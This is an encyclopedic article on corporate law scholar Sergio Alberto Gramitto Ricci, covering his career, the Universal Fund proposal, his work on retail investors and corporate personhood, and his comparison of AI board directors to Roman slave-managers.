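# The career and published work of Sergio Alberto Gramitto Ricci

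## Education, legal practice and academic posts

Sergio Alberto Gramitto Ricci is an Italian-trained scholar of corporate law and an associate professor at the Maurice A. Deane School of Law at Hofstra University, in Hempstead, New York. He writes about who owns shares in large companies, how much say ordinary people have in those companies, and what kind of legal person a corporation is. He wrote "Artificial Agents in Corporate Boardrooms" (Cornell Law Review, 2020), on whether artificial intelligence should take part in a board of directors' decisions. Some sources shorten his name to Sergio Gramitto.

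The article found readers outside corporate law. In his CV of about August 2024, Gramitto Ricci lists an interview about it with Forbes in February 2021, another on a Fordham University law podcast in May 2024, and a Spanish translation for an Ecuadorian law journal. The translation is weaker evidence of outside interest than the interviews, since he was also guest-editing a special issue of that journal on AI in legal practice. People had reason to want a corporate lawyer's opinion. An employer can hand most office tasks to a machine without permission, but a board seat is a legal office with powers and duties, so whether an AI system could hold one is first a question of corporate law and only then one of engineering. Gramitto Ricci had also spent several years advising boards.

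Some basic terms come up throughout his work. A corporation is a legal person, which means it can hold rights and duties. It can own property, sign contracts and appear in court in its own name, apart from the human beings (natural persons, to lawyers) involved in it. Its shareholders usually receive a portion of any dividends and vote to elect directors. The directors make up the board, which has the legal power to manage the corporation or oversee its management. In a large company, the board leaves daily business to executives. People often call shareholders the owners, and so have Delaware judges, whose decisions are very important in American corporate law. In *Total Governance*, Gramitto Ricci and Greenwood (2025) object to the word because shareholders may not run the firm or treat its assets as their own, as an owner could. Shareholders elect directors, who must then use their own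 judgment even when they know what the shareholders want.

This arrangement allows thousands of people to fund a business that none of them has time to run. It also gives directors and executives control of other people's money, which they may want to use for their own purposes. A chief executive might buy a rival firm mainly because the heads of bigger companies earn more. Agency costs are the losses that arise when those who run a business pursue their own interests instead of those of the people they serve. Gramitto Ricci and Greenwood give an example without using the term. They write that in good years, managers are as likely to raise their own pay or expand the business as to pay more to shareholders. Much of corporate governance, the rules and practices that determine who makes decisions in a corporation and to whom they answer, exists to limit these losses.

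### Education

All the degrees Gramitto Ricci lists are Italian. He completed a first degree in legal sciences at the University of Milan in November 2007 and a Laurea Magistrale (master's-level degree) in law there in October 2009. His final mark was 110 e lode, the highest possible.

He wrote his Laurea Magistrale thesis on tracking stocks in the United States and Italy, working on it as a visiting researcher at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in spring 2009. A tracking stock is a class of shares whose returns follow the results of one division of a company instead of the whole. For example, a carmaker with a thriving software business can sell shares that pay dividends according to the software profits while keeping that business inside the same corporation. The buyers remain shareholders of the carmaker, with no separate claim on the software division's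 assets and no board of their own. One set of directors must therefore divide money and opportunities between two groups of shareholders who want different things, a problem related to his later scholarship on boards.

He received his Ph.D. in the law of business and commerce from Bocconi University, also in Milan, in April 2015. Bocconi gave him a full fellowship, but he wrote the dissertation in the United States, as a visiting scholar at Cornell Law School from July 2013 to January 2015. His adviser was Lynn Stout, a corporate law professor at Cornell who later became his co-author. The dissertation was on the origins and attributes of corporations, particularly why those who fund a business leave its management to others. He then spent part of spring 2015 at Sydney University's law school, researching the same questions. Cornell hired him soon after his time there as a visiting scholar.

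Hofstra Law's faculty profile, *Sergio Alberto Gramitto Ricci*, lists a "JD, Univ Milan", which could lead American readers to think that Gramitto Ricci holds an American-style J.D. (juris doctor). The J.D. is the standard American professional law degree, which students normally begin after a bachelor's degree in another subject. Italian students can study law straight from secondary school, and Milan awarded him the Laurea Magistrale. In his CVs he adds "J.D. equivalent" in brackets after the Italian title to help American readers. Most likely somebody at Hofstra dropped the word "equivalent" when filling in a list of familiar abbreviations, and turned "Legal Sciences" into a "BS" in the same way. Hofstra does not explain the entries. Brooklyn Law School's *Sergio Alberto Gramitto Ricci*, a profile from a later visiting post, uses the Italian title.

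### Legal practice in Milan

Between his Laurea Magistrale and his doctorate, he worked as a lawyer at the Milan firm Galbiati, Sacchi e Associati from 2009 to 2012. He advised the boards of banks and listed companies on corporate governance, securities regulation and banking regulation.

In 2012 he moved to mergers and acquisitions, the buying, selling and combining of companies, and advised boards and investors until 2013. When a merger is proposed, directors may have to decide quickly whether to sell the company, using figures that somebody else prepared, and some of them will lose their seats if they agree. During this period his firm lent him for three months to the legal office of Cerved, an Italian business-information company, where he helped managers with deals and the design of strategic projects.

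By the time he wrote about boardrooms, he had dealt with real ones as outside counsel and watched managers at work from inside a company. This experience is a limited credential because he had only just graduated when it began, so much of it was presumably junior work. He also names no board clients or transactions, though lawyers rarely can. *CV Sergio Alberto Gramitto Ricci*, in a version from about January 2023, lists the merger firm as Gattai, Minoli & Partners, while the two 2024 versions list it as Pedersoli Gattai. The dates, duties and months at Cerved are the same in all three, which suggests that the firm changed its name and he updated the entry.

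### Academic posts

Most of the record of his career comes from those three CVs, all of which he wrote himself, and from university web pages. The web pages add less confirmation than their number suggests. UMKC School of Law (the University of Missouri–Kansas City), Brooklyn Law School and Hofstra Law all describe his work as "trailblazing" and share whole sentences, so their staff evidently worked from one biography, quite possibly one he wrote. Still, he would be unlikely to invent a job in a CV that other law professors read, and wherever another source covers one of his past posts, it agrees with the CVs to within a month or two. Only his CVs give the exact months he spent at Cornell and at Monash University. Searching under several spellings of his name may turn up more, since VoiceAmerica's *Sergio Alberto Gamitto Ricci*, a guest biography for an internet radio show, misspells his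 surname.

An adjunct teaches individual courses, usually part-time. A visiting professor teaches for a fixed period, often a term or a year, sometimes while holding a permanent job elsewhere. A tenure-track post is a trial period of several years, after which the university decides whether to grant tenure, a job with strong protection against dismissal. A fellowship in an American law school usually gives a scholar a year or two to write before applying for a tenure-track post. The dates come from the CV of about August 2024, except in the last row.

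| Dates | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | Cornell Law School | Adjunct professor |
| 2016–2019 | Cornell Law School | Assistant director, Clarke Program on Corporations & Society |
| January 2018–June 2019 | Cornell Law School | Visiting assistant professor |
| August 2019–September 2021 | Monash Business School, Melbourne | Lecturer (tenure-track) |
| September 2021–August 2023 | New York University School of Law | Jacobson Fellow |
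| January–May 2023 | Hofstra | Visiting associate professor |
| May 2023 | University of Milan | Visiting professor |
| From August 2023 | University of Missouri–Kansas City | Associate professor |
| From August 2024 | Brooklyn Law School | Visiting associate professor |
| By January 2025 | Hofstra | Associate professor |

At Cornell he taught business organizations, the basic American course on companies and partnerships, along with comparative corporate governance and a course on corporations and other legal persons. He also helped to run the Clarke Program, which organised academic events, outreach and scholarship on the relationship between corporations and society. In April 2016 the program held a roundtable in New York on corporations as legal persons, where he presented a paper that he published three years later. With Gerald Torres he taught a course on the law and policy of food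 systems, and he lists an $80,000 university grant from 2017 for developing it.

Monash gave him his first tenure-track job. He taught Australian corporations law to a class of more than 200, and the Cornell Law Review article came out while he was there. After two years he left for a non-tenure-track fellowship at New York University (NYU). NYU School of Law's *Past Law and Business Entrepreneurship Fellows* confirms that he held it from 2021 to 2023. The position was junior for someone six years past his doctorate. One of the current Jacobson fellows is still a doctoral candidate, according to NYU School of Law's *2026-2027 Law and Business Entrepreneurship Fellow*. He does not say why he moved, but his CV of January 2023 strongly suggests that he was looking for a permanent post in the United States. In it he marks one unfinished paper, "The Vitruvian Shareholder", with the words "job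 talk", meaning the paper that a candidate presents to a faculty that is thinking of hiring.

The Hofstra visit fell within the NYU fellowship. His January 2023 CV lists the visit as ending in June and the fellowship in July, but the 2024 versions give May and August. The later dates are more reliable because he wrote the 2023 CV before either post had ended. He then became an associate professor at Kansas City in August 2023, where his courses included one on corporations, law and technology. That November he returned to Hofstra to present "The Vitruvian Shareholder" at a workshop. This may have been part of a hiring process or just an ordinary workshop, as he also presented the paper at Gonzaga University that month.

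The start date of his present job at Hofstra is harder to establish because sources from the second half of 2024 conflict. Gramitto Ricci's CV from about August 2024 lists Kansas City as his current employer and a visit to Brooklyn as about to start. Brooklyn Law School's *A Trio of Visiting Professors Add Extra Vigor to Our Robust Faculty* (2024), dated 17 September, also describes him as an associate professor at Kansas City who was visiting for the autumn. Yet a copy of Hofstra Law's *Full-Time Faculty* from August 2024 lists him among the regular associate professors. That date is plausible because the directory names Jenny Roberts as dean, and she described 2024–2025 as her first year in the role. The earliest firm date from Gramitto Ricci himself is January 2025, when he signed *Total Governance* as an associate professor at Hofstra. Its author's note also identifies him as co-founder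 and president of the Center for Retail Investors & Corporate Inclusion, which promotes research and education on individual investors.

Hofstra had most likely hired Gramitto Ricci by August 2024 and added him to its directory immediately, while he kept a promise to teach the autumn term at Brooklyn. Brooklyn would then have based its description of him on a CV that was about to go out of date. It is unclear whether his Hofstra contract started that August or the following January.

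Gramitto Ricci's current post is at Hofstra, although two other schools kept outdated information about him online. In November 2025 Kansas City still hosted his CV from about June 2024, which gives his post there as running to the "Present", and in June 2026 Brooklyn Law School still listed him as a visiting professor. Hofstra Law (2025) included him in the faculty news of its report for 2024–2025, and in June 2026 his profile there gave his rank as associate professor and his recent course as business organizations. The rank alone does not show whether he has tenure, since American law schools use it for professors with and without tenure. No news of a promotion or a move had surfaced by early December 2026.

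## Proposals and studies on who owns and influences corporations

Hofstra Law describes Gramitto Ricci's "main strand of research" as the study of how share ownership and corporate governance affect ordinary people's ability to take part in the corporate sector. Taking part means receiving some of the profits and having a say in decisions. He first proposed a new institution that would give people both. In 2021 he asked whether small investors who were already buying shares on their phones could gain a say on their own.

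### The Universal Fund

Gramitto Ricci and Lynn Stout, his former doctoral adviser, proposed a private fund that would give citizens income and influence from corporate shares in *Corporate Governance as Privately-Ordered Public Policy* (2018). Lawyers use "private ordering" to mean institutions that people set up voluntarily, without the state. He and Stout expanded the idea with Belinfanti into a book for general readers, *Citizen Capitalism* (2019), which came out after Stout's death in April 2018.

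Companies and individuals, especially very rich ones, would donate stock to the Universal Fund, which would hold it in one portfolio, much as a mutual fund does. Every US citizen aged 18 or over could have one free share in the fund. In an earlier summary of the article, Stout and Gramitto (2017) wrote that all citizens would receive a share when they turned 18. In *Citizen Capitalism*, a policy brief with the same title as the book, Belinfanti (2019) proposed that people register for a share, as they do to vote.

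Holders could not sell their share, borrow against it or leave it to their children. When a holder died, the share would return to the fund, slightly raising everyone else's portion. The fund could not trade its stock either, and would give it up only when someone else forced it to, for example when a company bought back its own shares. Belinfanti recalls that Stout compared the portfolio to a lobster trap, because assets go in and do not come out. Stout and colleagues chose this design because a shareholder who can never sell has no interest in pushing up the share price for a few months.

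Because the Universal Fund could not sell its shares, it could respond to abusive companies only by voting against their directors. By contrast, a reviewer of *Citizen Capitalism* in Eurasia Review points out, Norway's state investment fund, one of the book's models, sells its shares in companies that it catches in abusive practices.

The fund would distribute its dividends and other income, after costs, equally among participants. Belinfanti calculates that a $1 trillion fund yielding 2.25% a year would pay $100 a year to each of 225 million people, or $225 if only 100 million signed up. Her largest example is a $30 trillion fund that would pay each person $3,000 a year. She puts the value of the entire US stock market at about $30 trillion, so a fund of that size would have to own all of it or hold enormous amounts of bonds and property, which she would allow.

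The income would therefore be small for a long time. The votes might matter sooner, because $1 trillion in American shares was then about 3% of the market, enough to decide a close election of directors if most citizens voted the same way.

Getting those votes to citizens is the hardest part of the design. Stout and Gramitto expected "rational apathy" to stop most people from sending in their own voting instructions, because studying a corporate election takes time and one vote rarely changes the result. So they relied on proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote and can cast the votes themselves. Each citizen would choose an adviser, the fund would pay the fee, and anyone who didn't choose would get no dividend. Belinfanti offers two other versions. In one, citizens comment on general voting guidelines and the fund applies them. In the other, each citizen votes a tiny fraction of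 every share in the portfolio, and the fund adds up the fractions and counts only whole shares.

The people running the fund would have little opportunity to enrich themselves because they would earn a fixed fee and could not pick stocks. This is a sensible answer to the problem of agency costs. The advisers are a bigger worry. According to Eurasia Review, two advisory firms already dominate corporate votes, along with fund managers and other large investors. If most citizens picked one of those two, or whichever adviser was listed first on the form, much of the fund's power would go to a firm that nobody had elected. Somebody would also have to decide which advisers were acceptable, and an extract from the book in Princeton Info's *‘Citizen Capitalism’ Proposes New Way to Democratize the Economy* gives that job to the fund.

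Critics have mostly asked where the money would come from. The reviewer in Eurasia Review thought the government would have to expand tax incentives greatly to attract enough stock, and that private giving could not replace public schools and progressive taxes as a remedy for inequality. When an interviewer raised similar doubts in Eurasia Review's *Citizen Capitalism* interview, Gramitto Ricci replied that 189 people had already signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth, but lacked a way to coordinate their gifts. He said companies would donate to please the public and gain a patient shareholder, and could give shares they had bought back anyway.

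His reply shows that rich people intend to give money away, but not that they would choose this fund over endowing a hospital or a foundation under their own name. Belinfanti puts American companies' charitable giving at about $20 billion a year, so they would need 50 years to fill a $1 trillion fund even if they gave to nothing else. But she also cites a forecast that $27 trillion will pass from American estates to charity by 2061, and $1 trillion is less than 4% of that. A fund that paid people $100 a year is therefore imaginable, but one that paid $1,000 would need more than a third of those bequests.

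Stout and colleagues go too far when they write that their plan "benefits almost everyone and harms no one". When a company buys back shares and cancels them, each remaining shareholder owns a larger part of the company. If it gives the shares to the fund instead, those shareholders have paid for the purchase and get nothing for it. The tax deductions that Belinfanti recommends would also cost the government revenue, even though the fund takes no public money directly. These costs may be worth paying, but pension savers and taxpayers would bear some of them without choosing to.

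Gramitto Ricci preferred a private fund to a public one. In the Eurasia Review interview, he argued that a government scheme could change with every election, and that Alaska's state fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend, depends on oil money that the whole country could not match. He liked the German system, in which workers fill about half the seats on a company's supervisory board, but thought it might be too big a change for American law. A universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, would give people money without influence. He hoped that a say in companies would also give people some sense of purpose if automation took their jobs.

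In *Beating Shareholder Activism at Its Own Game*, a review in a law and economics journal, Blair (2020) called the plan bold but also examined where it was likely to run into problems. The most practical follow-up listed in Gramitto Ricci's 2024 CV is Hiromi Konishi's 2023 article on adopting the fund in Japan. The CV mentions no donor or pilot.

### Small investors after GameStop

In early 2021, shares of GameStop, a struggling video-game retailer, and AMC, a cinema chain, rose to record prices, according to Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent scholarship. Many of the buyers were retail investors, individuals who buy shares with their own money, and they traded on phone apps and encouraged each other on online forums such as WallStreetBets. In *Meme Corporate Governance*, Aggarwal, Choi and Lee (2023) call the coordination unprecedented and write that it led scholars and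 practitioners to predict that the big investment institutions would weaken.

Gramitto Ricci and Christina Sautter, then a law professor at Louisiana State University, were among the optimists and called the newcomers "wireless investors". In 2017 Gramitto Ricci had designed a fund on the assumption that most people would not bother to vote, but in 2023 he and Sautter published an article with "Apathy Obsolescence" in its title.

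The theory they challenged holds that small shareholders have little reason to study the candidates and vote. Suppose a woman owns $1,000 of stock in a $10 billion company, and better directors would make the company worth 5% more. If those directors won, she would gain $50 whether or not she voted, and with one ten-millionth of the votes, she would almost certainly not decide the election. She does better to skip an evening of reading about the candidates and leave that work to other shareholders, which economists call free riding. If every small shareholder reasons this way, managers and large funds decide the election among themselves. Gramitto Ricci and Sautter (2023) accept that apathy and free riding have kept retail investors from using their votes.

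*Wireless Investors & Apathy Obsolescence* (2023) approaches the problem through game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Apps and the internet make it easier to follow a company and vote. Forums let thousands of small shareholders act together, so each can expect others to join in. Forums also create social capital, the trust and mutual obligation that build up in a group, which could lead members to expect one another to vote. In the invented example, voting becomes easier for the woman, her side is more likely to win, and she gets some approval from her online friends for having voted.

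This is a reasonable account of how apathy could end, but GameStop is weak evidence that it was ending. People bought GameStop shares hoping to make money, and those who stayed out could not share in the gain. A better board, however, benefits every shareholder, including those who ignored the election, so a forum member can cheer on a campaign and still leave the voting to others. Online approval might be enough to persuade members to vote, but the rush to buy shares doesn't show that it is.

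The second difficulty is the effort of deciding how to vote. In their 2023 Fox Business opinion piece, *New Hollywood blockbuster depicts a triumph for savvy retail investors*, Gramitto Ricci and Sautter wrote that online tools allow people to stay informed, coordinate and vote "at effectively no cost". That is roughly true of casting a vote. Reuters (2025) gives an idea of how much there is to decide first: if a typical company puts nine questions to its shareholders each year, someone with a fund that tracks 500 companies could face 4,500 decisions. Fund companies usually make those decisions for their customers, and a person who owns only GameStop and two other stocks would face far fewer. But the figure does apply to the Universal Fund, because its citizens would hold a little of everything.

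Gramitto Ricci and Sautter (2021), in *Corporate Governance Gaming*, predicted that small investors would use their votes to pursue social and environmental causes because of the generation they belong to. If so, shareholders themselves would push companies to serve workers, customers and the public. The prediction rests partly on surveys. *WallStreetBets, GameStop, and the Rise of ESG Retail Investors* (2021), their summary of the article, cites a Morgan Stanley paper on individual investors' interest in sustainable investing and a United Nations climate survey that reached people through games. ("ESG" stands for environmental, social and governance concerns.) Such surveys record what people say they care about, and many people who say they worry about the climate will never vote as shareholders.

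Records of actual votes would be better evidence. Belinfanti cites an estimate that only about 27% of Americans who owned shares directly voted in corporate elections in 2017, compared with 56% of the voting-age population in the 2016 presidential election. The estimate is a useful baseline from before the boom in phone trading, but it cannot show whether the boom changed anything. To support the claim that apathy is obsolete, turnout among small shareholders would need to have risen after 2021 and stayed up once the excitement passed. The prediction about social causes needs a further test, because shareholders can turn out in large numbers and still vote for whatever they think will raise the share price.

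Gramitto Ricci and Sautter did not expect the apps to be enough on their own. Jill Fisch, another corporate law scholar, had weighed the benefits and risks of the retail investors' return and welcomed it. Gramitto Ricci and Sautter (2022) responded to her in *The Corporate Forum*. The forum is a means for retail investors to engage with companies online. In a blog post the same year, Gramitto Ricci and Sautter (2022) added that any such effort needs widespread education. They want investing classes to be mandatory, at least in high schools, and to cover the power that shareholders have over corporations. This proposal is more modest than the claim that apathy is obsolete, and more convincing, since education addresses the effort of deciding how to vote.

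### Regulation, a research center and later papers

On 9 October 2023, Gramitto Ricci and Sautter sent the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, a comment letter on its proposed rule on predictive data analytics, software that forecasts or steers what investors do. A broker could use such software to find which app notifications make a customer trade more often, and earn more from the extra trades whether or not the customer profits. The proposal would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralize such conflicts of interest. Hofstra Law describes Gramitto Ricci's work with policymakers as an effort to keep the stock market as accessible as possible, including for underprivileged minorities. This suggests that the letter's main concern was access. A broad rule could have reduced access by making cheap apps more expensive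 to run. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 without adopting it.

Gramitto Ricci notes in his CV that Public.com, a trading app, quoted him and featured one of his articles in a 2023 report. Trading companies have their own reasons to like research that presents retail investors as a force for good, so Public.com's interest in his arguments is not independent support for them, though it does not count against them.

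The Center for Retail Investors & Corporate Inclusion followed in 2024 and continues the argument for education. Gramitto Ricci listed himself that year as its founder and incoming director, and its tasks included academic events and campaigns for investing education.

Gramitto Ricci was also working on "The Vitruvian Shareholder", which he had used when looking for a permanent post. He had presented it in Lisbon in July 2022, at a session on the present and future of corporations in society. In mid-2024 he listed it as forthcoming in the Florida Law Review Forum.

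*Total Governance*, which Gramitto Ricci wrote with his Hofstra colleague Daniel Greenwood and published in the Journal of Corporation Law in 2025, starts from the observation that everyone has values that conflict with making as much profit as possible. Hardly anyone, they argue, would choose profit every time, especially when the amount at stake is small. A saver might happily give up a few dollars a year to keep a river clean, yet the company that holds her savings may behave as if she would not. They propose letting a wide crowd of people with a stake in large public companies help steer those companies through social media and other online communication. Unlike in the earlier work, people would not need shares, or at least a share in a fund, to have any influence. But because the crowd would lack the legal force of a shareholder's vote, its influence would depend on the directors' willingness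 to listen.

*The Shareholder Democracy Lie* (Gramitto Ricci, Greenwood and Sautter, 2025), a working paper, is the most recent of these papers and, to judge by its title, the least hopeful about shareholder voting. It compares the rhetoric of shareholder democracy with political democracy. Its subjects include unequal share ownership, the position of women and non-White investors, and the power of the largest fund managers. In a political election each citizen has one vote, while in most corporate elections each share has one. According to *Citizen Capitalism*, as quoted in Eurasia Review, the richest tenth of Americans own more than 90% of all shares. Even if every small shareholder voted, they would lose to the rich whenever the two groups disagreed. Phone apps and investing classes cannot change that unless they also change who owns the shares, which was the purpose of the Universal Fund.

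## From Roman law to artificial intelligence

Gramitto Ricci's doctoral dissertation was about the origins of corporations and their delegated management, whereas his papers on share ownership take the existence of corporations for granted. In his 2024 CV, he describes the dissertation research as "at the junction" of present-day American corporate law and Roman law.

People who own a business together may delegate its management either because they lack time or because they do not trust each other to run it. In 1999, Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout built a well-known theory of the board on a similar idea. They argued that shareholders, executives and employees all accept a board's control because none of them would want the others to have it.

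### The origins of the corporation

He continued the inquiry in "Archeology, Language, and Nature of Business Corporations", the paper from Cornell's 2016 roundtable on legal persons, which the Mississippi Law Journal published in 2019. Gramitto Ricci traces the corporate form to ancient Rome and studies the words first used to describe and regulate corporate bodies. He uses the results to ask what a business corporation is today. He thinks the word "person" creates a problem in corporate theory and that the early vocabulary can help with it.

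A Roman example shows why the vocabulary might matter. The jurist Ulpian wrote that a debt owed to a corporate body is not owed to its members, and that the members do not owe the body's debts. He stated this rule without using the word "person", though it separates the group from its members, which is much of what legal personhood does.

Modern lawyers use the word "person" for corporations, and it can mislead them. In August 2018 Gramitto Ricci sat on a panel about corporate personhood in *Masterpiece Cakeshop*, a US Supreme Court case about a baker who refused on religious grounds to make a wedding cake for a same-sex couple. The bakery was a corporation. A lawyer who takes "person" to suggest a human being can easily assume that because the bakery has a right to sign contracts, it also has a right of conscience. If the word only means something that can hold rights and duties, the lawyer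 has to argue for each right separately.

History can expose that kind of slide, but it cannot determine which rights corporations should have now. The Roman origin is also open to dispute. In *Perpetual by Nature*, Anello (2022) traces the corporate form to the thirteenth-century theory of Pope Innocent IV. Roman law had no general doctrine of corporate personality, so the two accounts are compatible if Rome had the institutions and medieval lawyers supplied the theory.

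Gramitto Ricci wrote "Sacred Corporate Law" (2021) with Giancarlo Anello and Mohamed Arafa for a symposium called "Corporate Capitalism and the City of God". The paper brought religion into the inquiry. His project with Robert Hockett and Gerald Torres, still unfinished in 2024, concerns legal personhood for artworks. A painting that was a legal person could, for instance, hold money for its own restoration and sue an owner who damaged it. A human guardian would act for it, as directors do for a company.

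In early 2023 Gramitto Ricci listed the artwork project as a chapter for a handbook on NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that collectors were then trading. His interest dated back to at least May 2018, when he presented the "Archeology" paper at a Bocconi workshop held in Stout's memory. The workshop was about how the corporate form could serve later generations in matters of art, cultural heritage and natural features.

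### Slaves as business managers

Gramitto Ricci's article on AI directors, *Artificial Agents in Corporate Boardrooms* (2020), also starts in Rome. He writes that Roman businessmen often ran joint businesses through highly intelligent slaves whom they owned in common and who lacked full legal capacity. He then turns to corporations looking to delegate decisions to "uberintelligent machines".

Historians support the basic picture. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci write in *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses* that research since the 1980s has shown that Romans could organize a business around a slave and assets his master entrusted to him. Their evidence covers the second century BC to the second century AD. They write that the slave was co-owned "in some cases", so Gramitto Ricci's "often" may be too strong. But his comparison depends on co-ownership, because a company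 also has several shareholders and one management.

Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, explain that under early Roman law a contract bound only those who made it, so a supplier who sold to a slave trading for his master could not sue the master. The supplier could not sue the slave either, because a slave was not a legal person. The master was liable for certain wrongs the slave committed, but not for the slave's business debts. Suppliers therefore became reluctant to deal with other people's slaves.

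The praetors, the magistrates responsible for litigation, gradually gave suppliers and customers six ways to sue the master. Some depended on the *peculium*, a fund that legally belonged to the master but was managed by the slave as if it were his own.

| Remedy | When a supplier or customer could use it | What the master owed |
|---|---|---|
| *Actio exercitoria* | The master had put the slave in charge of a ship | The whole debt, if the deal fell within the slave's appointment |
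| *Actio institoria* | The master had appointed the slave to manage a shop or other business | The whole debt, with the same condition |
| *Actio quod iussu* | The master had ordered the particular deal or approved it afterwards | The whole debt |
| *Actio de peculio* | The slave had traded on his own initiative with a *peculium* | No more than the *peculium* |
| *Actio de in rem verso* | The master's own property had gained from the deal, even without his knowledge | No more than the gain |
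| *Actio tributoria* | The master knew that the slave was trading with the *peculium* | A division of the trading stock in which the master had no priority |

Suppose two brothers own a slave who runs an oil shop, and he buys oil on credit for 1,000 sesterces. If the brothers appointed him to manage the shop, the supplier can claim all 1,000 from them. If they only gave him a fund, or *peculium*, worth 600, the supplier can claim no more than that, and the brothers may first deduct whatever the slave owes them. If he owes them 200, the supplier gets 400. But if they knew about the trading, and the whole fund is trading stock, then under the *actio tributoria* they share it with the supplier in proportion to what each is owed. The fund covers half of the 1,200 he owes in total, so the supplier gets 500 and the brothers get 100.

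### Where the comparison holds and fails

The user of an AI system, like a Roman master with a slave, relies on something the law treats as property to make decisions the user cannot fully predict and has no time to check. Other lawyers had noticed the similarity before Gramitto Ricci. Heine and Quintavalla trace it back to a 2011 article by Ugo Pagallo, who later considered a "digital peculium", a fixed sum of money to back an AI system's dealings. SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* applies the Roman rules on slaves to software agents that do business online.

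The comparison works better for a trading program than for a board. The Roman remedies protected outsiders, and modern law already protects them because the corporation is a legal person and is bound by its board's commitments. Unless the company goes bankrupt, the oil supplier has no reason to care whether a human or a program placed the order. Shareholders are more exposed to a bad board decision, and would lose money if an AI system persuaded the board to sell the company for too little. But they are in the position of the Roman masters, and none of the six remedies helped a master whose own slave had served him badly.

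Heine and Quintavalla point out further differences. The praetors could consider how a rule would affect the slaves' behavior. With AI, the threat of a lawsuit might make a software developer more careful but would not change how the software behaves. Roman law also required proof that the slave was at fault. Because fault is difficult to apply to a program, Heine and Quintavalla suggest asking about mistakes or unpredictable behavior instead. They add that slaves could do a far wider range of work than AI could autonomously, though that difference has shrunk considerably since they wrote.

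The most serious difference is that slaves were human beings. In *Serviles personae in Roman Law* (2018), Pelloso describes how the law of sale and agency treated them sometimes as mere objects and sometimes as real individuals. Masters benefited from both, since they needed a slave's judgment to haggle over a price or assess a cargo, and kept the profit because the law gave the slave almost no rights. Presenting this arrangement only as a clever way to delegate leaves out the coercion. Gramitto Ricci's opening lines describe it in the neutral language of capacity and property, which suits a question about legal status but omits what the slaves suffered.

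The comparison does no harm to software that feels nothing, but if an AI system had feelings and wishes of its own, the word "slave" might be accurate. *Artificial Intelligence in Ancient Rome*, a paper on Roman philosophy, asks whether AI will lead to a new type of slavery. In *Back to (for) the Future*, Deibel (2021) argues that the search for AI accountability is still confined to the old division between persons and things, and that the modern version of this division is more limited than the Roman law of slavery was.

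Wallace (2024) compares corporations themselves to Roman slaves, arguing that they are slaves because shareholders own them, and that their enslavement explains why they pursue profit so relentlessly. Wallace wants to free them. Gramitto Ricci and Greenwood would reject the premise, since they deny that shareholders are owners in the ordinary sense. The comparison apparently applies as easily to the company as to the machine that might help run it, which is a reason not to rely much on the likeness alone.

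### Roman remedies for the accountability gap

Gramitto Ricci uses Rome to introduce the questions of what role AI can play on boards and what would follow if it played one. Heine and Quintavalla use Rome to look for liability rules. They define the accountability gap as a missing link between a law and a responsible decision or action. The gap can arise when an AI system decides alone, when several systems learn from each other, or when a person and a system decide together. Their examples of joint decisions include a surgeon working with a robot and a bank employee who refuses a mortgage after a program has scored the applicants as risky.

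A board with both human and AI members would face the same difficulty. After a disastrous merger, it might be impossible to tell whether the directors or the software had made the crucial mistake. For joint decisions, Heine and Quintavalla borrow from the *actio de in rem verso*. They propose that the owner of the AI system should compensate the injured party if the owner benefited from the collaboration, even when nobody can establish who was to blame. The owner could then try to recover the money from the producer or programmer. This rule works well for a bank's customers but much less well for the shareholders of the merged company, because the company would be paying them with money that was already partly theirs.

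Heine and Quintavalla draw two general lessons from Rome. One is that several remedies can exist side by side, each suited to a different kind of business. The other is that liability rules develop gradually, and that lawmakers have to choose where to begin. Lawmakers who want to encourage owners to experiment limit the owners' liability first, while those more concerned about customers and suppliers start with full liability and relax it later.

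The first lesson is well supported, since the six remedies did coexist. But historians disagree about the order in which they appeared. Most think full liability came first, while Luuk de Ligt argues that limited liability did. Heine and Quintavalla admit that the evidence is too thin to decide. They still infer that giving AI systems limited liability at the start "is not as fantastic as one may think", but Roman history offers no more support for starting with limited liability than for starting with full liability.

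### How the article came about

Gramitto Ricci's doctoral work on Roman law probably led him to the article about AI. This is an inference, but a strong one, because he worked on both subjects at the same time. He presented the AI paper in Minneapolis on 5 February 2018 and the "Archeology" paper in New York eight days later. That August, a post about him on the Business Law Prof Blog had "the technology and archeology of corporate law" in its title.

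The subject was also in the news while he was writing his dissertation. In May 2014, the press reported that a venture capital firm had named an algorithm called Vital to its board of directors (Möslein, *Robots in the Boardroom*). The appointment was closely relevant to his research on why companies delegate their management, but there is no evidence that it influenced him.

Gramitto Ricci discussed the question in *Sergio Alberto Gramitto Ricci on Inviting Artificially Intelligent Directors into the Boardroom*, a May 2024 episode of the Fordham podcast Bite-Sized Business Law. The episode notes list how he became interested in AI on boards, followed by the Roman comparison. No transcript has been published, so his own account is not available in text.

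Gramitto Ricci's first listed presentation of the AI paper was at a workshop on comparative business law at Fordham on 2–3 February 2018, just before the Minneapolis seminar. He presented it at the University of Milan in April and at the Pontifical Catholic University of Ecuador, in Quito, in July. The Quito university's law journal later arranged the Spanish translation, so the visit may have led to the translation.

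In June 2019 he was the discussant for a paper by Dirk Zetzsche at a Cornell workshop on AI in corporate boardrooms. Enriques and Zetzsche thank him, among many others, for comments and conversations on the topic. He presented his own paper again at Monash that August, within weeks of starting his job there, and in Brisbane on 13 March 2020.

The Cornell Law Review dates the article 15 March 2020. Anat Alon-Beck interviewed Gramitto Ricci about it for Forbes the following year. She had known him since her time as a doctoral student at Cornell, and The Wealth Advisor's repost of the interview, *Artificial Intelligence In The Corporate Boardroom*, quotes her calling him a "long-time friend". The interview is therefore weaker evidence of the article's reach than its publication in Forbes suggests. ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022, so when Gramitto Ricci wrote about uberintelligent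 machines, directors had no widely available program that could read and discuss their board papers.

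## The case against AI directors

In the abstract of "Artificial Agents in Corporate Boardrooms", Gramitto Ricci raises two questions about AI on boards but doesn't answer them. He answered them in a February 2021 Forbes interview with Anat Alon-Beck, saying that unaccountable AI should neither replace human directors' decisions nor influence them.

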